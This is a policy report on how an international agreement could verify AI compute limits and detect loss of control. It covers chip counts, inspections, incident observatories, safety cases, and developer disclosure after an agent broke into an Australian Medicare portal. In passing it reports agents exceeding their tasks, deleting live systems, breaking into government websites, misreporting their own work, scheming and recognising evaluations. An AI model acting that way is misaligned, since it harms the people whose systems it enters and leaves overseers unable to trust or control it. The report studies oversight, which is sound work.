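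Employees may know things that no instrument records, such as a manager's decision to skip a safety test. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government could prevent employees from contacting an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Interviews also let employees share what they know without having to contact an inspector first.

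Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable, and too much of a security risk, for an agreement to depend mainly on them, but they note that states could arrange checks by people fairly quickly. The 2026 article in AI Frontiers relies more on people and proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology. That would expose company secrets, and Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that China cannot accept rules that open model weights and training processes to outsiders.

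| Method | Against a state | Against criminals | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Shows missing or surplus chips | Helps to trace smuggled chips | Shows who has enough chips to train a frontier model |
| On-site inspection | Confirms chip numbers and finds tampering | Checks customer records and protection of weights | Checks containment, if inspectors can see the developer's tests |
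| Hardware monitoring | Can expose a secret training run | Helps only if records link each task to a customer | Can record unexpected connections |
| Intelligence | Can find large undeclared sites | Can follow shipments and payments | Shows little of what happens inside a laboratory |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Can reveal hidden sites and false logs | Can reveal careless checks on customers | Can reveal skipped tests and ignored warnings |

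### What existing proposals neglect

Koopmanschap and Barten sort these methods by purpose. Under an agreement that limits compute, states have to keep new chips from going to unmonitored places, find the chips that are already there, and stop monitored sites from breaking the rules. They call the last of these preventing "escape from the control regime", which refers to facilities and their chips, not to an AI system.

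The eight proposals, which include the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the two studies led by Harack and Wasil, concentrate on sites that are already under control. Seven would use on-site inspectors, but only three would inspect chip factories, and two include no method of finding hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two jobs, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough to stand out on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container. One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample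 and missed all four smaller ones.

Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But they could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were actively hiding it.

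Some proposed limits are far below what satellites can detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. The four proposals that cap training differ a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A lower cap means more potential violators and smaller sites for inspectors to find.

The estimate of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection. If states tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

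This gap is serious for misuse but matters less for loss of control. A state planning an attack has every reason to hide a site. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe has less reason to hide and will probably be working in a declared data centre. The proposals do cover declared data centres, but most of their checks there concern how much computing the chips do and what kind. Few deal with whether the developer could stop a model that misbehaved.

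### Why chips stand in for uranium

Inspectors would count chips for much the same reason the IAEA accounts for uranium. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, transport and supply with power, so states can control it more easily than data or algorithms. The supply chain is also narrow, as Belfield and Miotti pointed out. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that, in the worst case, states could halt production.

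AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient governments can withhold as effectively as the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and expects Chinese companies to catch up with the leading manufacturers in time. Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, it adds, while the value of AI increases gradually with its quality. The commentary recommends modelling AI governance on standards organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. It also stresses that AI is not a weapon, but that is a poor answer to the fear of losing control, because an AI system could cause great harm without anyone using it as a weapon. The commentary's doubts about controlling chips apply to both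 misuse and loss of control.

The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb changes little, but dangerous AI may not always need large data centres, as Belfield warned. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms will improve fast and that developers will learn to spread training across many sites. They still think verification could work if it covers small data centres as well as large ones. Inspectors would then have many more sites to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

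The comparison fails most clearly for model weights. An inspector can detect a theft of uranium by measuring the stock, but copying model weights leaves the original and every chip in place. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting power to a data centre as a last resort, but that would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

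### Watching systems already in use

Inspectors in data centres would also miss much of what AI systems do after companies release them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose looking for loss of control in open sources, meaning information anyone can legally collect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigations, and developed two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes and acquires resources by itself, an ability current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond its task. This has already happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, where an AI coding agent was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

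Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that such systems might leave. Their interviewees considered output the most reliable sign that an agent is out of control, for instance when it does far more than its task requires or applies great sophistication to a trivial goal. Network traffic is another trace, because many agents depend on models run by a few cloud companies, and an unexpected connection to one of those companies could reveal an agent. This would not work for agents that run on their owners' machines or on a developer's own chips, as OpenAI's did. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They published in June 2026, before the breach at Hugging Face, so they could not test their ideas against it.

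The Loss of Control Observatory already uses one of these methods. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its staff search the social network X for posts that include screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them. They look for scheming, which they define as an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They score each report out of nine, count only those that score at least five, and remove duplicates. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and reports 698 incidents, none catastrophic, from more than 183,420 transcripts collected between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more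 discussion does not easily explain the increase.

Reported AI loss-of-control incidents rose again in July to more than 300, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). News of the Hugging Face breach may have prompted some users to report behaviour they would otherwise have ignored. The incidents vary widely. In one, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its user could have a place, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

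The observatory believes its figures are too low because they count only incidents that somebody notices, recognises as important and posts about on X. Most of the reports in 2026 came from software developers, so an agent in a government office or a bank is less likely to appear in the data. The observatory also cannot see agents that AI developers use only inside their own laboratories. Its advantage is speed, since posts can reach analysts within minutes. The EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need the information within hours.

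An international body would also need a way to judge how serious the reports are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers five warning levels, from 0 to 4. Level 1 applies when warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in live systems, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. In August 2026, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. In December, Verma (2026) wrote in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories had moved quickly to lock down their agents, but that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI capabilities.

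Bollinger and colleagues want a permanent international network of monitors, independent of AI developers and any single country. Philanthropic money could pay for it at first. The network would collect public information itself and rely on AI security institutes for data that companies do not publish, such as records of how their models behave in use.

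## What evidence would count?

An international body that had collected all this information would still have to decide what it is evidence of. Some of it may show compliance and some may show safety, and a developer can have one kind of evidence without the other.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in the company's own tests. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user for permission. An inspector who measured only the size of the training run would not have found these problems.

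A company can also break an agreement by training a harmless model. It might train a weather-forecasting model with twice the permitted compute and never declare the run. Even if tests showed that the model was harmless, other states would want to know about the run, because the same chips could train something more dangerous next time.

Complying with a limit on compute also does not keep a developer's models at a fixed level of danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) points out that AI would keep improving under such a limit because developers would find better training data and algorithms. Companies already keep evidence of compliance separate from evidence about risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI 2026). Its separate Preparedness Framework covers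 how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### What a chip count can prove

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs larger than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, but they run at 40% of full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

- Speed of the whole site: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
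- Time to reach the limit: 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

If the owner switched the chips on 60 days ago, the site has performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations at that rate, and no run there can have passed the limit. But a careful inspector would not rely on the 40% figure, since the owner might use the chips more efficiently than most. At full speed they would reach the limit in 58 days, so the inspector could clear the site only if the chips had been running for less time than that.

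For an older site, the count shows only that the owner could have broken the rule. In a year the 20,000 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for two forbidden runs or for thousands of small, permitted ones. To find out which, the inspector would need the chips' activity logs or another inspection method. The calculation also assumes that the owner has no second site sharing the work.

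Chip counts and dates could rule out a violation at this site for much longer under a high limit than under a low one. The site would take about 35 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and almost four years to reach the highest, 10²⁷.

The arithmetic doesn't measure how the model behaves. Two companies could each train for 145 days on identical chips, and one might get a model that follows instructions while the other gets one that deceives its testers.

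### What a clean test record can prove

Now suppose that testers give a model 3,000 independent tasks and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before such a record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The answer here is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

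If tests show only that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, they cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day once people use it a million times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero. Testers would need three million tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to one failure a day, and more than a billion to lower it to one a year. One failure a day is tolerable if an agent books the wrong hotel room, but not if it breaks into a hospital's network.

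The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and they don't resemble a criminal's use, because he searches for the rare request that gets past the safeguards. Finke describes a 2025 study in which Zou and colleagues paid testers to make a system produce harmful output. The testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

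Tests for loss of control may be unreliable because some models already behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations, making audits less reliable. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model could pass them all by recognising them as tests.

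### Safety cases

Test results are more useful as part of a safety case, an argument that divides a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot do serious harm outside the company while it is in training. The developer would have to show that the model has no route to the internet, that a team of attackers tried and failed to find one, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the model quickly. The 3,000 clean tests would support one step of this argument, and a reviewer could challenge any of the others.

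*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and took "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Within one country, a regulator may decide, but states that sign a treaty would have to agree.

OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is difficult to foresee.

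The documents described by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to reply. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if anyone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

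OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had begun using safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover how staff or customers later use a model. thezvi doubts that following all of them would give a developer an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would give reviewers much more to learn from, since failed attempts are probably more common than escapes.

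### Who could judge a safety case?

At OpenAI, senior staff judge the company's own argument, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Some outsiders have also had a part since 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One group, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened when staff used the models, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to the documents behind its safety cases.

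OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The four groups will collect safety evidence, but thezvi objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to set up a standards organisation by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors. The planners have not decided whether it should run tests itself, though some doubt that the American government's testing centre has enough resources.

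Common standards would make it easier to compare companies' safety cases. But China would have little reason to accept the verdict of an organisation founded by three American competitors, and the same is true of a smaller country that depends on their models.

The network of AI security institutes looks like the better starting point, because the institutes answer to governments rather than companies. An institute could judge the safety cases of developers in its own country, and a second institute could repeat part of the work. That second review would be much harder between rival countries, since anyone who reads a full safety case learns a lot about how the developer built the model.

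Rival states could fall back on checking whether developers followed safety procedures. An inspector could confirm that a safety case exists, that somebody outside the training team wrote a dissent, and that a run paused when nobody answered an alert. This compliance evidence is useful and fairly easy to check, but a developer can follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### When could states raise a limit?

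States that cap training will eventually have to decide when developers may build larger models. Finke looked at eight existing treaties, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The treaties mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. An accurate condition would be met only once the danger had fallen, even if companies with money at stake tried to satisfy it on paper. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether states have met it. States would also want to keep some freedom to leave, and may trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty. Accuracy and verifiability generally conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. A fixed date, for example, is easy to verify but doesn't show whether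 AI has become safer.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition; the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
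| Safety research and society's readiness advance | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke's grades are qualitative judgements, and they show a milder trade-off between accuracy and verifiability than the general argument implies. Progress in safety gets "high" for accuracy and still "medium" for verifiability. It is also the broadest condition, and Finke lists different practical tests for each danger. For misuse, states could require a system that attackers cannot induce to produce harmful output, as Zou and colleagues tried to show. For AI that escapes control, they could require researchers to identify all the concepts a model uses internally and explain its output from them. Researchers have no agreed way of doing this yet.

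The high grade given to incident counts as verifiable evidence seems too generous, because Finke admits it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its maker. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. A period with few incidents under the limit would be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

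Finke recommends a five-year limit whose signatories would include the United States' NATO allies and China. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then vote on its proposals. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could withdraw at four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

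This plan keeps the limit in place while postponing the hardest question, but it gives a state that wants the limit to end a reason to reject every proposal. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough.

Finke also ranks accuracy first and verifiability only third, assuming that governments come to fear AI as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The same paper assumes that no state could force another to stop, so reputational damage would be the main deterrent. Reputation works best when a breach is plain to everyone, which seems to me a reason to rank verifiability higher.

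OpenAI has proposed a condition of this kind for companies. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would test whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

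The proposed limits rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Perplexity comes closer to measuring a model's ability than compute does, but it is harder to check. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, whereas an inspector can count chips without relying on the developer's software.

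### Checking one source against another

The IAEA rarely has to trust a single source. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools used in State evaluation, the agency's roughly annual judgement of whether a country is keeping its nuclear commitments. Analysts combine the country's reports, inspectors' findings, and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. A government that lies in its declaration therefore has to make the lie fit the inspectors' measurements and the trade records.

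Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each tool and assessed how practical it would be. Krawec rated a public database of open information about AI development as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. Krawec rated voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, and could add incident reports or detailed results from simulated attacks. Krawec rated itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre as having low feasibility for now, because only a central body with legal powers could demand them. A chip count like the one in the worked example depends on such a list.

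Krawec's approach suits compliance evidence best. The owner's declaration of 20,000 chips, the inspector's count and the customs records should all agree, and any difference gives the inspector something to pursue. Safety evidence offers much less to compare, because the developer holds the model, the test results and the logs. Before release, outsiders may have no other source unless assessors work inside the company, as Apollo's will. Krawec also notes that nobody has yet written formal standards for verifying AI development, so analysts who found conflicting accounts would have no agreed benchmark for judging them.

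### False alarms and missed cases

All this evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from each kind of error depends on whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. Under the misuse premise, raising an alarm usually means accusing a government or a company. If the accusation is false, an innocent party may face sanctions, leave the agreement or retaliate. Even a disputed accusation can do damage. Finke notes that Russia suspended its part in New START after alleging American violations, and that the United States and Russia have each accused the other of breaking the ban on biological weapons. Violations also get missed, and Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to one under that same ban.

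If the concern is loss of control, a false alarm may only stop a harmless training run for a few hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor at OpenAI flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue, whereas in a dispute about cheating it would normally fall on the accuser. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

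A simple calculation shows how much the two standards should differ. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a missed case and *p* the chance that an alarm is real. Acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). Stix and colleagues drew the boundary for bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. If a missed escape costs that much and a needless pause costs $1 million, a developer should pause whenever the alarm has more than about one chance in 1,400 of being real. If a false accusation against a state would do as much harm as a missed violation, the accuser should wait until the charge is more likely true than not.

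The figures are only illustrative, and a pause is more damaging if rivals keep training. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to A News. Too many false alarms are also dangerous, since staff who have dismissed 200 of them may dismiss the next one too quickly.

The two dangers also leave different amounts of time to gather evidence. The forbidden run in the worked example takes 145 days, so an inspector who suspects it has weeks to gather more evidence before accusing anyone. An agent that has reached outside systems may leave its operators only minutes to respond. An international body responsible for both dangers would therefore need a low threshold for asking a developer to pause and a much higher one for alleging a breach. It would also have to keep pause requests separate from allegations, because a government that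 expects every pause to count against it has a reason to hide warning signs.

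## Are AI developers suspects or partners?

AI developers, like governments, have reasons to hide warning signs. They may share what they know more readily with an international body that offers help than with one that fines them. But a body that depends on their goodwill learns only what they choose to tell it. How far it should trust them depends partly on whether it wants to prevent misuse or loss of control.

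### One company, three roles

If the concern is misuse by criminals, an AI developer is a partner, because it guards the model weights and can see which customers are trying to use its models for fraud or hacking. An international body could treat it much as the police treat a bank that robbers might target, by passing on warnings, recommending better security and penalizing it only for carelessness. The developer has its own interest in protecting the weights, which are its most valuable property. It has less incentive to vet customers, because it loses income from every account it refuses.

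If the feared threat is a state, the developer may be working for it, even if the company is privately owned. In June the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and in October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. The force will coordinate federal policy so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A Chinese inspector would have little reason to think that an American laboratory would reveal something its government wanted hidden, and an American inspector in China could have the same doubt. Each inspector would treat the company's records as part of the state's declaration.

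When an international institution is meant to prevent loss of control, the developer both creates the hazard and holds most of the evidence about it. The institution has to suspect that the company has misjudged its own model, but it needs the company's engineers to check.

One company can play all these roles in the same week. Thieves may be trying to steal its weights while officials give it instructions and one of its agents escapes from a test. If an international body used the company's report about the agent to accuse its government of breaking a treaty, the company would have a strong reason to stop sharing information with that body. Keeping pause requests separate from allegations would therefore also require separate staff.

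### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

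The dates, in Australian time, are as follows:

- **19 June:** The agent gets into the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
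- **11 September:** Staff at Services Australia notice the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a weakness.
- **19 September:** The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email.

The Australian government heard nothing about the breach for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September.

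On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had considered the breach a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

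Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also supported mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

Kwon plausibly describes a company that had no procedure for telling a foreign government that its agent had broken in. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that a few days after the email, OpenAI published its own reporting protocol and a list of incidents that left out the Australian case. Caution about incomplete facts doesn't explain the omission very well, since the company had already told the agency concerned. The Australian side also worried about publicity, and some of the tabled messages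 show government staff asking whether OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Reasons for suspicion

Commercial pressure gives developers a motive to test less and disclose less. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned management, months before the Hugging Face breach, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In the same month, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at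 a valuation that Görgen puts above $2 trillion. Bad news is very expensive for a company in that position.

Developers have also published less than they knew. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's development of new models had sped up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR did not accuse Anthropic of deception, but a foreign government that had only the public report would have underestimated the pace.

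A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. The risk is high in AI because few people understand the most capable models, and most of those who do work for the companies or depend on them for access. Görgen objects that the standards organisation planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would let companies that concealed their own incidents draft the reporting rules. An international body would recruit from the same small group of experts. Even METR, which refuses payment, accepts access and tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*.

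### Reasons for partnership

Nobody outside the companies can search their records at the necessary scale. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using some 7,000 specialised chips. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

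Outside investigators have had far less time and equipment. The three who examined the Hugging Face breach got six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

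Developers don't notice everything, though. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, discovered two intrusions that OpenAI had missed, in which its agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Cooperation matters even more for near misses, where something goes wrong but does no harm. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it. August learned of it only because the university had volunteered for an audit, and found that most organisations keep no such records. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied, because the chatbot wasn't a high-risk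 system and nobody was harmed.

August does not conclude that goodwill is enough, and calls for a legal deadline for reporting incidents, registration of frontier models before release, and independent audits of testing as well as finished products.

### When silence is cheaper

Punishing developers who report incidents can lead them to stay silent. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, and being caught would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million. A developer that considers only costs will report the incident if reporting costs less than $10 million and hide it if reporting costs more.

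With a fine of 25 for the original failure, silence is cheaper by 15. A body could fix this in several ways:

- It could cut the fine for incidents that developers report themselves to less than 10.
- It could raise the chance of discovery above 25%, because 0.25 × 100 = 25.
- It could raise the cost of being caught above 250, because 0.1 × 250 = 25.

Kwon's answer about the Medicare email suggests that the chance of discovery can be well under 10%. If it were 2%, a developer that would lose 10 by reporting would still stay silent unless it would lose more than 500 by being caught.

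Waiving the fine may not be enough either, because a company that reports an incident also faces bad headlines, lawsuits and nervous investors. If these cost it 15 and staying silent costs 10, silence is still cheaper even with no fine. A no-blame policy therefore also needs a credible threat of punishment for concealment, so the two sides of the argument are less opposed than they look.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows about the incident. A company could save $500,000 a day by not looking for incidents, and it would then know of none to conceal. Rules against concealment would have to cover companies that fail to keep logs or search them.

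Employees who know about an incident raise the chance of discovery if they aren't afraid to speak. Before OpenAI signed agreements with its outside evaluators, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attributed their firing to how they had communicated with evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, such fear lowers the 10% chance of discovery.

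### Aviation's way of investigating without blame

Civil aviation has the best-known partnership between investigators and the companies they investigate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

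The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers help explain the wreckage but do not run the inquiry. Investigators work separately from courts and prosecutors, and they protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses unless the competent authority decides that disclosure matters more. They aim to publish a final report within a year.

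Some countries extend the idea to near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

Under these rules, Australia would have led the investigation in the Medicare case. The United States would have sent a representative with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and Australian investigators would have had a right to help examine the evidence instead of waiting to be offered a briefing. The engineers could have spoken freely about what went wrong in their tests, because their statements would have been hard to use against them.

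The crash-investigation model fits AI poorly in several respects. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, but Australia did not know for 83 days that there was anything to investigate. Crash investigators usually hold the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas OpenAI held the logs. A crash report that takes a year still helps because aircraft types stay in service for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. The convention covers only civil aircraft, and a similar rule for AI would leave out military laboratories. Crash investigators can also call on experts who do not work for the manufacturer, and AI has few such independent experts.

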